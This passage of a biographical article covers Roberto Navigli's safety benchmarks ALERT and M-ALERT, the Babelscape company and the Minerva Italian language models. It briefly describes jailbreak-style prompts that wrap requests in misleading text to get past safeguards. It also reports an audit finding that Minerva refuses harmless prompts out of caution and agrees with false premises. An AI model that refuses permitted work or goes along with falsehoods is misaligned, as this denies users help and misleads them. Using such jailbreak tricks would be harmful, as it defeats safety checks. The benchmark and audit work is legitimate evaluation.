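Navigli also co-authored two tests of whether LLMs give harmful answers. *ALERT* (2024), with Simone Tedeschi again as lead author, introduced more than 45,000 prompts designed to provoke such answers, sorted into 6 broad and 32 narrower risk categories. About 14,000 are plain requests, and about 31,000 use tricks to get around a model's safeguards, such as adding misleading text before or after the request. An automatic classifier can judge each answer, and the results by category show where a model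 is weak. Another team used the benchmark to check its own safety training in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024).

ALERT contains no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The ALERT paper recommends using the benchmark with a separate test of helpfulness.

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (December 2024) introduced M-ALERT, a multilingual version of ALERT with 75,000 prompts in five languages. It showed that a model's safety can differ between languages. Models trained to follow instructions were safer than their base versions, while size mattered less. The published results for both benchmarks cover models from 2024 or earlier. Sapienza NLP also had a paper on LLM safety accepted for LREC 2026, a conference on language resources.

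### Babelscape

Navigli founded Babelscape in 2016 with Francesco Maria Tucci, who is its chief executive. The company is a Sapienza spin-off, a business set up to use university research. Navigli is its scientific director, a post the company also calls head of research.

Babelscape sells multilingual text-analysis software and builds custom systems. Its products include WordAtlas, the commercial knowledge graph related to BabelNet, and two tools called Comprehendo and Extraggo. They rely on tasks that Navigli's group has long studied, such as WSD, entity linking and extracting relations from text. More recently, the company has started working on systems that connect an LLM to a knowledge base so the model can retrieve facts before it answers.

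Babelscape says little about its customers, but one known project is Adriano, a robot for the Rome Chamber of Commerce. Navigli led the Babelscape team that developed the robot's language abilities. When Adriano was presented in March 2025, the Italian press called it the first robot employee in the country's public administration.

Babelscape has also signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's National Institute of Korean Language. The signing took place in Seoul on 16 September, probably in 2026, since the company's announcement gives no year but appears among that year's news. The two are exploring the use of LLMs to match BabelNet to entries in Urimalsaem, an open online dictionary that the institute launched in October 2016. Good matches would give BabelNet Korean vocabulary from a national dictionary, which could help fill the gaps in ordinary words that its automatic methods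 leave.

### Between the university and the company

People and money move in both directions between Sapienza NLP and Babelscape. The company helps fund the group and pays for five industrial doctoral posts, in which its employees do research under agreements with Sapienza. Tedeschi listed both affiliations on the 2023 paper about superhuman scores, and Navigli did the same on the 2025 study of word senses.

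Public money supports some of this joint work. The 2025 study received funding from FAIR, the Italian research programme paid for by EU recovery funds, and from a national grant scheme. Two of its five authors listed only Babelscape as their affiliation, and the code is in the company's public repository.

Babelscape's *A Decade of meaning* (2026) lists "two ERC Grants" among the company's milestones, along with 50 research papers and six EU projects. The ERC awarded both grants to Navigli, and the first had ended by the time the company was founded in March 2016, so the claim makes more sense as a description of where the technology came from.

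Babelscape sells the commercial edition of BabelNet and says its technology was transferred from Navigli's group, but its public description of the arrangement doesn't specify who owns which rights or whether the university receives a share of the income. Navigli also has a commercial interest in explicit word meanings remaining useful. This doesn't make his research wrong, and the 2025 study included results that were awkward for specialised systems, including his own, but it is a reason to value tests by groups with no stake in the outcome.

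### Posts and honours

Most of the entries below appear in Navigli's profile at Sapienza University of Rome. The reasons given for the awards are shortened from the awarding bodies' own statements.

| Year | Honour or post | Reason or role |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Marco Somalvico prize, Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence | Best young Italian researcher in AI, for a highly innovative personal contribution |
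| 2013–2020 | Associate editor, *Artificial Intelligence* journal | Chair of its awards committee in 2021–2022 |
| 2015 | META Prize, Multilingual Europe Technology Alliance | Overcoming language barriers with BabelNet |
| 2017 | Prominent paper award, *Artificial Intelligence* | The 2012 BabelNet paper |
| 2021 | Program co-chair, ACL-IJCNLP | Scientific programme |
| since 2022 | Advisory board, *Natural Language Processing Journal* | Advice to the journal |
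| 2023 | Prominent paper award, *Artificial Intelligence* | The 2016 NASARI paper |
| 2023 | Fellow, ACL | Multilingual lexical resources and a unified approach to word and sentence meaning |
| 2024 | Fellow, European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) | Pioneering work on understanding text in and across many languages |
| 2024 | Fellow, European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) | A general distinction for scientists advancing the field |
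| 2025 | Fellow, AAAI | Multilingual language understanding, knowledge resources, disambiguation and semantic parsing |
| 2025 | Capo d'Orlando Prize | The Minerva language models |
| 2025 | General chair, ACL | Overall direction of the conference |

He is also an action editor for *Transactions of the ACL* and for ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles submissions to ACL's conferences. An action editor oversees a paper's reviews and recommends or decides the outcome.

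Both paper awards came from a journal where he held posts. He was an associate editor in 2017 and chaired the awards committee until the year before the NASARI award, though there is no sign that he took part in either decision. The four fellowships are broader evidence of his standing because they come from separate organisations and recognise more than one paper.

One of Navigli's two ACL conference posts was program co-chair in 2021, when ACL met jointly with the International Joint Conference on Natural Language Processing (IJCNLP). Program chairs recruit the senior reviewers, oversee the reviewing, make the final decisions on which papers to accept and put together the programme.

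Navigli was general chair of ACL 2025, which ran in Vienna from 27 July to 1 August and drew about 6,000 people. A general chair is responsible for the whole conference but usually leaves the choice of papers to the programme chairs. The job is to coordinate the people in charge of the programme, workshops, tutorials, publications and local arrangements, and to settle problems that involve more than one of these areas.

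## How was the Italian language model Minerva built, and how well does it work?

Since his European grants ended, Navigli's most prominent project has been the Minerva family of language models. It began within FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), the EU-funded programme that carries out Italy's national AI strategy. The National Research Council leads FAIR. Navigli's university page lists the programme's dates as 2022 to 2025 and its total budget for all projects as about €115 million. CINECA, the Italian university computing consortium, provided its Leonardo supercomputer to train the models.

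Navigli leads Minerva and co-leads FAIR's project on multimodal language models, which handle images or sound as well as text. His listed tasks on Minerva are coordination, choosing and evaluating models, safety and conversation. Edoardo Barba and Simone Conia, two younger researchers who led the project with him, worked on the training with several colleagues.

According to the dates Navigli gives, FAIR has ended, and it is unclear who funds Minerva now. When Babelscape announced the latest chatbot in June 2026, it credited Leonardo's computing power but named no funding programme.

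### The models

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 350M | April 2024 | 350 million | 70 billion |
| Minerva 1B | April 2024 | 1 billion | 200 billion |
| Minerva 3B | April 2024 | 3 billion | 660 billion |
| Minerva 7B | November 2024 | 7 billion | 2.48 trillion |
| ChatMinerva | June 2026 | builds on Minerva 7B | further training, amount not stated |
| "MinarvaE" | reported November 2026 | 20 billion | not stated |

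The three smallest models went first to researchers in FAIR. Navigli said in *AI made in Italy*, Sapienza University of Rome's announcement of 23 April 2024, that each had been trained on over 500 billion words. That can only be true of the 3B model, since the other two were trained on far fewer than 500 billion tokens.

Minerva 7B followed on 26 November 2024. It uses the architecture of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, but none of its parameter values. Training took several weeks on 128 of Leonardo's graphics processors.

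### Why Italian needs its own vocabulary

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and builds any word outside it from smaller pieces. In an invented example, a vocabulary based mainly on English might split "sovranità" (sovereignty) into "sov", "ran" and "ità", while one based on Italian could store it whole. The model produces one token at a time, so splitting words into more pieces slows its answers. It also takes up more of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

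Sapienza NLP's *Model Card for Minerva-7B-base-v1.0* compares the average number of tokens per Italian word:

| Model | Vocabulary | Web text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 1.87 | 2.05 |
| Google's Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Minerva 3B | 32,768 | 1.39 | 1.66 |
| Minerva 7B | 51,200 | 1.32 | 1.56 |

Minerva 7B needs 29% fewer tokens than Mistral for Italian web text. Its context window of 4,096 tokens holds about 3,100 Italian words, but would hold only about 2,200 at Mistral's rate. Most of the gain comes from choosing better tokens rather than from a larger vocabulary, since Minerva 3B does nearly as well with a vocabulary about the size of Mistral's. Minerva 7B also uses slightly fewer tokens than Mistral on English text.

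An existing model can also be given a better vocabulary without pretraining it again from scratch. In *Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (2025), researchers put the smaller Minerva models' vocabulary into existing models, which reduced the number of tokens for Italian text by about 25% in Mistral 7B and by up to 16% in Meta's Llama 3.1.

### What the models read

The stronger argument for starting from scratch is the amount of Italian in the training data. Minerva 7B was trained on 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian, 1.14 trillion of English and 200 billion of computer code. Nissim (2026) points out in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* that only about 0.11% of the two trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2 were Italian. That is roughly 2 billion tokens, so Minerva's training data contained about 500 times as much Italian.

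Even so, the team did not have enough Italian text to match the English. It had about 850 billion tokens and used much of the text more than once to reach 1.14 trillion. Nearly all the Italian text came from the web. Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, EU law and Italy's official gazette together supplied less than half a percent of the tokens. Minerva's knowledge of Italian culture therefore depends mostly on what Italians put online and how well the team filtered it.

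Navigli and his co-authors later continued the pretraining of Minerva 7B with mathematical, encyclopaedic and copyrighted texts, and lengthened its context window. In *What We Learned from Continually Training Minerva* (Moroni, Bonomo and colleagues), they reported that both the choice of texts and the longer window substantially improved the model's performance.

### From predicting text to answering questions

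After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to do what a user asks. For Minerva 7B, the team used about 208,000 examples in Italian, 255,000 in English and 120,000 about code, according to the dataset list in Sapienza NLP's *Minerva 7B instruct v1.0*.

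The team then had Minerva write answers to new prompts. A version of Llama 3.1 judged the answers, and the team trained Minerva to produce more like those judged better. Minerva is therefore independent of American models only in its pretraining, since the later stages relied on them for both judgements and example answers.

The examples a chatbot learns to converse from affect how Italian it is. Malvina Nissim, a computational linguist at Groningen, argues that many "Italian" models learned from machine-translated or machine-written examples. In one dataset used by several other models, a translated exercise about anagrams no longer contains an anagram. Nissim treats Minerva as a different case because of its Italian pretraining, but notes that its instruction data also mixes native Italian with translated and synthetic text. More than 61,000 of the Italian examples in that data are the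 team's own machine translations, and about 4,800 are Italian conversations made for the project.

To make Minerva safer, the team wrote or adapted about 21,000 Italian examples covering all 32 risk categories of the ALERT benchmark. For 14,000 of them, it paired safe answers from models such as GPT-4 with unsafe ones from models such as Mistral, translated them automatically and had people check the result. People wrote the rest from scratch. In the public chat, a separate model also screened users' prompts and Minerva's answers. Because the team also trained Minerva on translated ALERT prompts, a good score on ALERT would no longer be strong evidence that Minerva is safe.

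### Results on ITA-Bench

The team built its own set of tests, ITA-Bench, to compare models in Italian. Its 18 benchmarks cover areas such as scientific knowledge, common-sense reasoning and mathematics.

Sapienza NLP's *Minerva Tech Page* describes the pretrained Minerva 7B as competitive with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The pretrained model beat LLaMAntino-2, an Italian adaptation of Llama 2, on most tasks. The instruction-tuned version did less well. According to the page, it "narrows the gap" between Modello Italia, a model from the Italian company iGenius, and stronger models such as Llama 3.1 and its Italian adaptation ANITA. On these tests, Minerva therefore still trailed the adapted models it was meant to improve on.

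Navigli later made a bolder claim in a newspaper article, *Collaborazione pubblico-privato. Solo così può nascere l'AI che ridefinirà il nostro domani* (2025). He wrote that the group's benchmarks had shown that an Italian model knows the country's language and culture better than foreign models of the same size. That may be true, but science and mathematics questions are a poor test of it. Nissim's criticism also applies, because many Italian benchmarks are translations from English.

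### An outside audit

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), Fabrizio Davide, of Italy's statistics institute, and the independent researcher Francesco Collovà tested the instruction-tuned Minerva 7B without the chat site's filter. They used 124 pairs of prompts about professional risks, each made up of a risky prompt and an almost identical harmless one. Minerva complied with both prompts in 59 pairs and refused both out of caution in another 20. It behaved differently in only 22.

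They also tested whether Minerva would accept false statements, using 25 facts and five ways of introducing a falsehood. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva accepted it for one to four of the facts. When they took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, Minerva accepted it for 18 of the 25. A question like this might be about the climate of Milan, "the capital of Italy".

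Davide and Collovà could often detect the true answer in Minerva's internal calculations even when it gave a false one. In 25 such cases, they removed the internal signal for the false answer, and Minerva then gave the correct one in 11. Removing a random signal never had this effect. They suspect that the training with an English-centred judge taught Minerva to agree too readily, but they did not test that explanation. They audited no other model, so their results don't show whether Minerva is worse than others of its size.

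### ChatMinerva

ChatMinerva, which Sapienza and Babelscape launched in June 2026, can read images and long documents and accept spoken questions. Its context window is 32,000 tokens, about eight times that of Minerva 7B. It can also search the web and use the results in its answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The developers trained it on millions of further examples, including users' conversations with Minerva 7B on the public site. A separate component again checks prompts and answers.

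Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatMinerva, the Italian AI with real-time web access, arrives* credited it with "an unprecedented level of reliability" for a model developed entirely in Italy. Alessandro Longo, writing for the same newspaper, was less impressed. Longo, in *How does ChatMinerva respond?*, asked it an old riddle: if a brick weighs a kilo plus half a brick, how much does it weigh? If x is the weight, then

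x = 1 + x/2

so x is 2 kilos. ChatMinerva answered 1.5 and referred to the brick as a tile. A fast version of ChatGPT got it right. When Longo asked ChatMinerva to write an article on a topic, it summarised a news story instead, and its summaries ran to only a few lines.

One riddle proves little, but the experts Longo spoke to had similar impressions. Antonio Chella, a professor of robotics at Palermo, found the answers often too brief. Antonio Cisternino of the University of Pisa blamed the model's size and called 7 billion parameters "very few now". OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI no longer publishes parameter counts, but Longo cites an outside estimate of almost 2 trillion for its current model, nearly 300 times as many as Minerva 7B. Only a small share of those parameters is used for any one answer, so the difference in computation is smaller.

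The team had warned that comparisons between Minerva 7B and commercial chatbots needed caution. Navigli was less careful at a London event in September 2025. According to AgenziaCULT's *IA, all'Iic di Londra incontro con Roberto Navigli e la sua "Minerva"*, he said that Minerva used less water and energy than "monsters" such as Gemini or ChatGPT but could be more accurate. The claim about water and energy is plausible for a model so much smaller. The claim about accuracy might hold for some narrow task, but the published results don't support it as a general comparison.

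### A model with 20 billion parameters

Navigli told Longo that a larger version would come in the autumn. On 25 November 2026, the news agency Adnkronos reported a new Sapienza model with 20 billion parameters. Pulcini (2026) spells the model's name as in the title, *MinarvaE*, which may be a misprint, since the other models in the family are called Minerva.

The new model has two features that the earlier ones lacked. The first is reasoning: it works through intermediate steps before giving its answer, which should help with puzzles like the brick. The second is a design called mixture of experts, in which a selector sends each token to only a few of many smaller networks, the experts. This lets a larger model run with the computation of a smaller one, although the computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory. It is not yet clear whether people can download the new model, or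 under what licence.

### The claim to be first

Navigli and his colleagues have called Minerva a first in several ways, and some of these claims are better supported than others. Babelscape advertises ChatMinerva as "the first Italian LLM". In his 2025 article, Navigli called Minerva the first LLM trained entirely in Italy and in Italian.

Nissim's history contradicts the broadest version of the claim. GePpeTto, from 2020, was trained from scratch on 14 gigabytes of Italian text. It had 117 million parameters, a third as many as the smallest Minerva, so whether it counts as large is debatable. IT5, from 2022, was trained on about 41 billion words of Italian and was built mainly to turn one text into another, such as an article into a summary. Both used a higher proportion of Italian than Minerva, which was trained on equal amounts of Italian and English.

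Modello Italia, which has 9 billion parameters, is a closer rival. Sapienza NLP acknowledged that iGenius had pretrained it with a focus on Italian. It was already available when the team evaluated Minerva 7B, so the claim that Minerva came first depends on the three smaller models from April 2024.

*Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models handle invented words, gives a narrower version of the claim, which is also the most defensible. It describes Minerva as, to the study authors' knowledge, the first LLM family pretrained from scratch with Italian as a primary language. "Family" excludes single models, and "a primary language" allows for the English half of the training data.

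### How open is Minerva?

Sapienza NLP calls the models "truly-open" and says that other researchers can replicate Minerva 7B. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minerva*, an independent assessment last updated in March 2026, gives a more mixed picture:

- Anyone can download the parameters of both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.
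- The team lists its training datasets, but it used only parts of some of them and has not published the selection.
- The team has released no training code, and there is no datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was made.

The team publishes the main training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. With these and the dataset list, another group with enough computing power could build a similar model, but not reproduce Minerva exactly. Minerva is still considerably more open than Llama or Mistral, whose makers do not disclose their training data.

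The assessment covers Minerva 7B. Babelscape presents ChatMinerva as open and transparent too, but its launch announcement describes an online service and mentions no download. Copyrighted texts could make full openness harder in future, since a university allowed to train on a book may not be allowed to republish it.

### "Millions, not billions"

In his 2025 article, Navigli argued for Minerva first on grounds of national independence. He called LLMs "a strategic infrastructure, on a par with energy or transport", which can affect a country's autonomy, culture and even democracy, and wrote that Italy cannot risk someone abroad "turning off the taps". He also argued that a public project lets outsiders check the data and algorithms, which the big technology companies keep hidden. He compared an Italian model to a native speaker, and a foreign one to a visitor who sees Italy through an English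 speaker's glasses.

He wants universities and companies to build this infrastructure together, with capital of "millions, not billions". Italy would contribute its data, much of which is unused. As examples of how such data can be used, he cites a chatbot that searches the work of the Chamber of Deputies, others for the culture ministry's digitised heritage, and hospital systems that help doctors write reports. He doesn't say that any of these run on Minerva. He also urges publishers to cooperate with developers, which would give journalists better tools for searching archives and checking sources. Cooperation would presumably also give models like his the edited Italian text that Minerva 7B mostly lacked.

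The main objection concerns scale. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ross, Minerva e la ricerca perduta della sovranità digitale europea* (2026) argued that Europe's real challenge is building the industrial scale to turn research into globally competitive platforms, rather than new rules or funding alone.

Navigli had anticipated a similar objection, that nobody can match the power of the big technology companies. He answered that "our weapons are creativity, brains and passion", but those companies also employ creative and capable people. His better argument is that Italy should aim instead for small, efficient models that run offline on modest devices and that people without expensive computers can adopt and improve. A budget of millions is realistic for building such models.

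Navigli's claim at the ChatMinerva launch that Europe and Italy could build "frontier AI technology" is much less realistic. Other Italian developers have already built much larger models. iGenius, now called Domyn, lists one with 355 billion parameters, nearly 18 times as many as Sapienza's new model.
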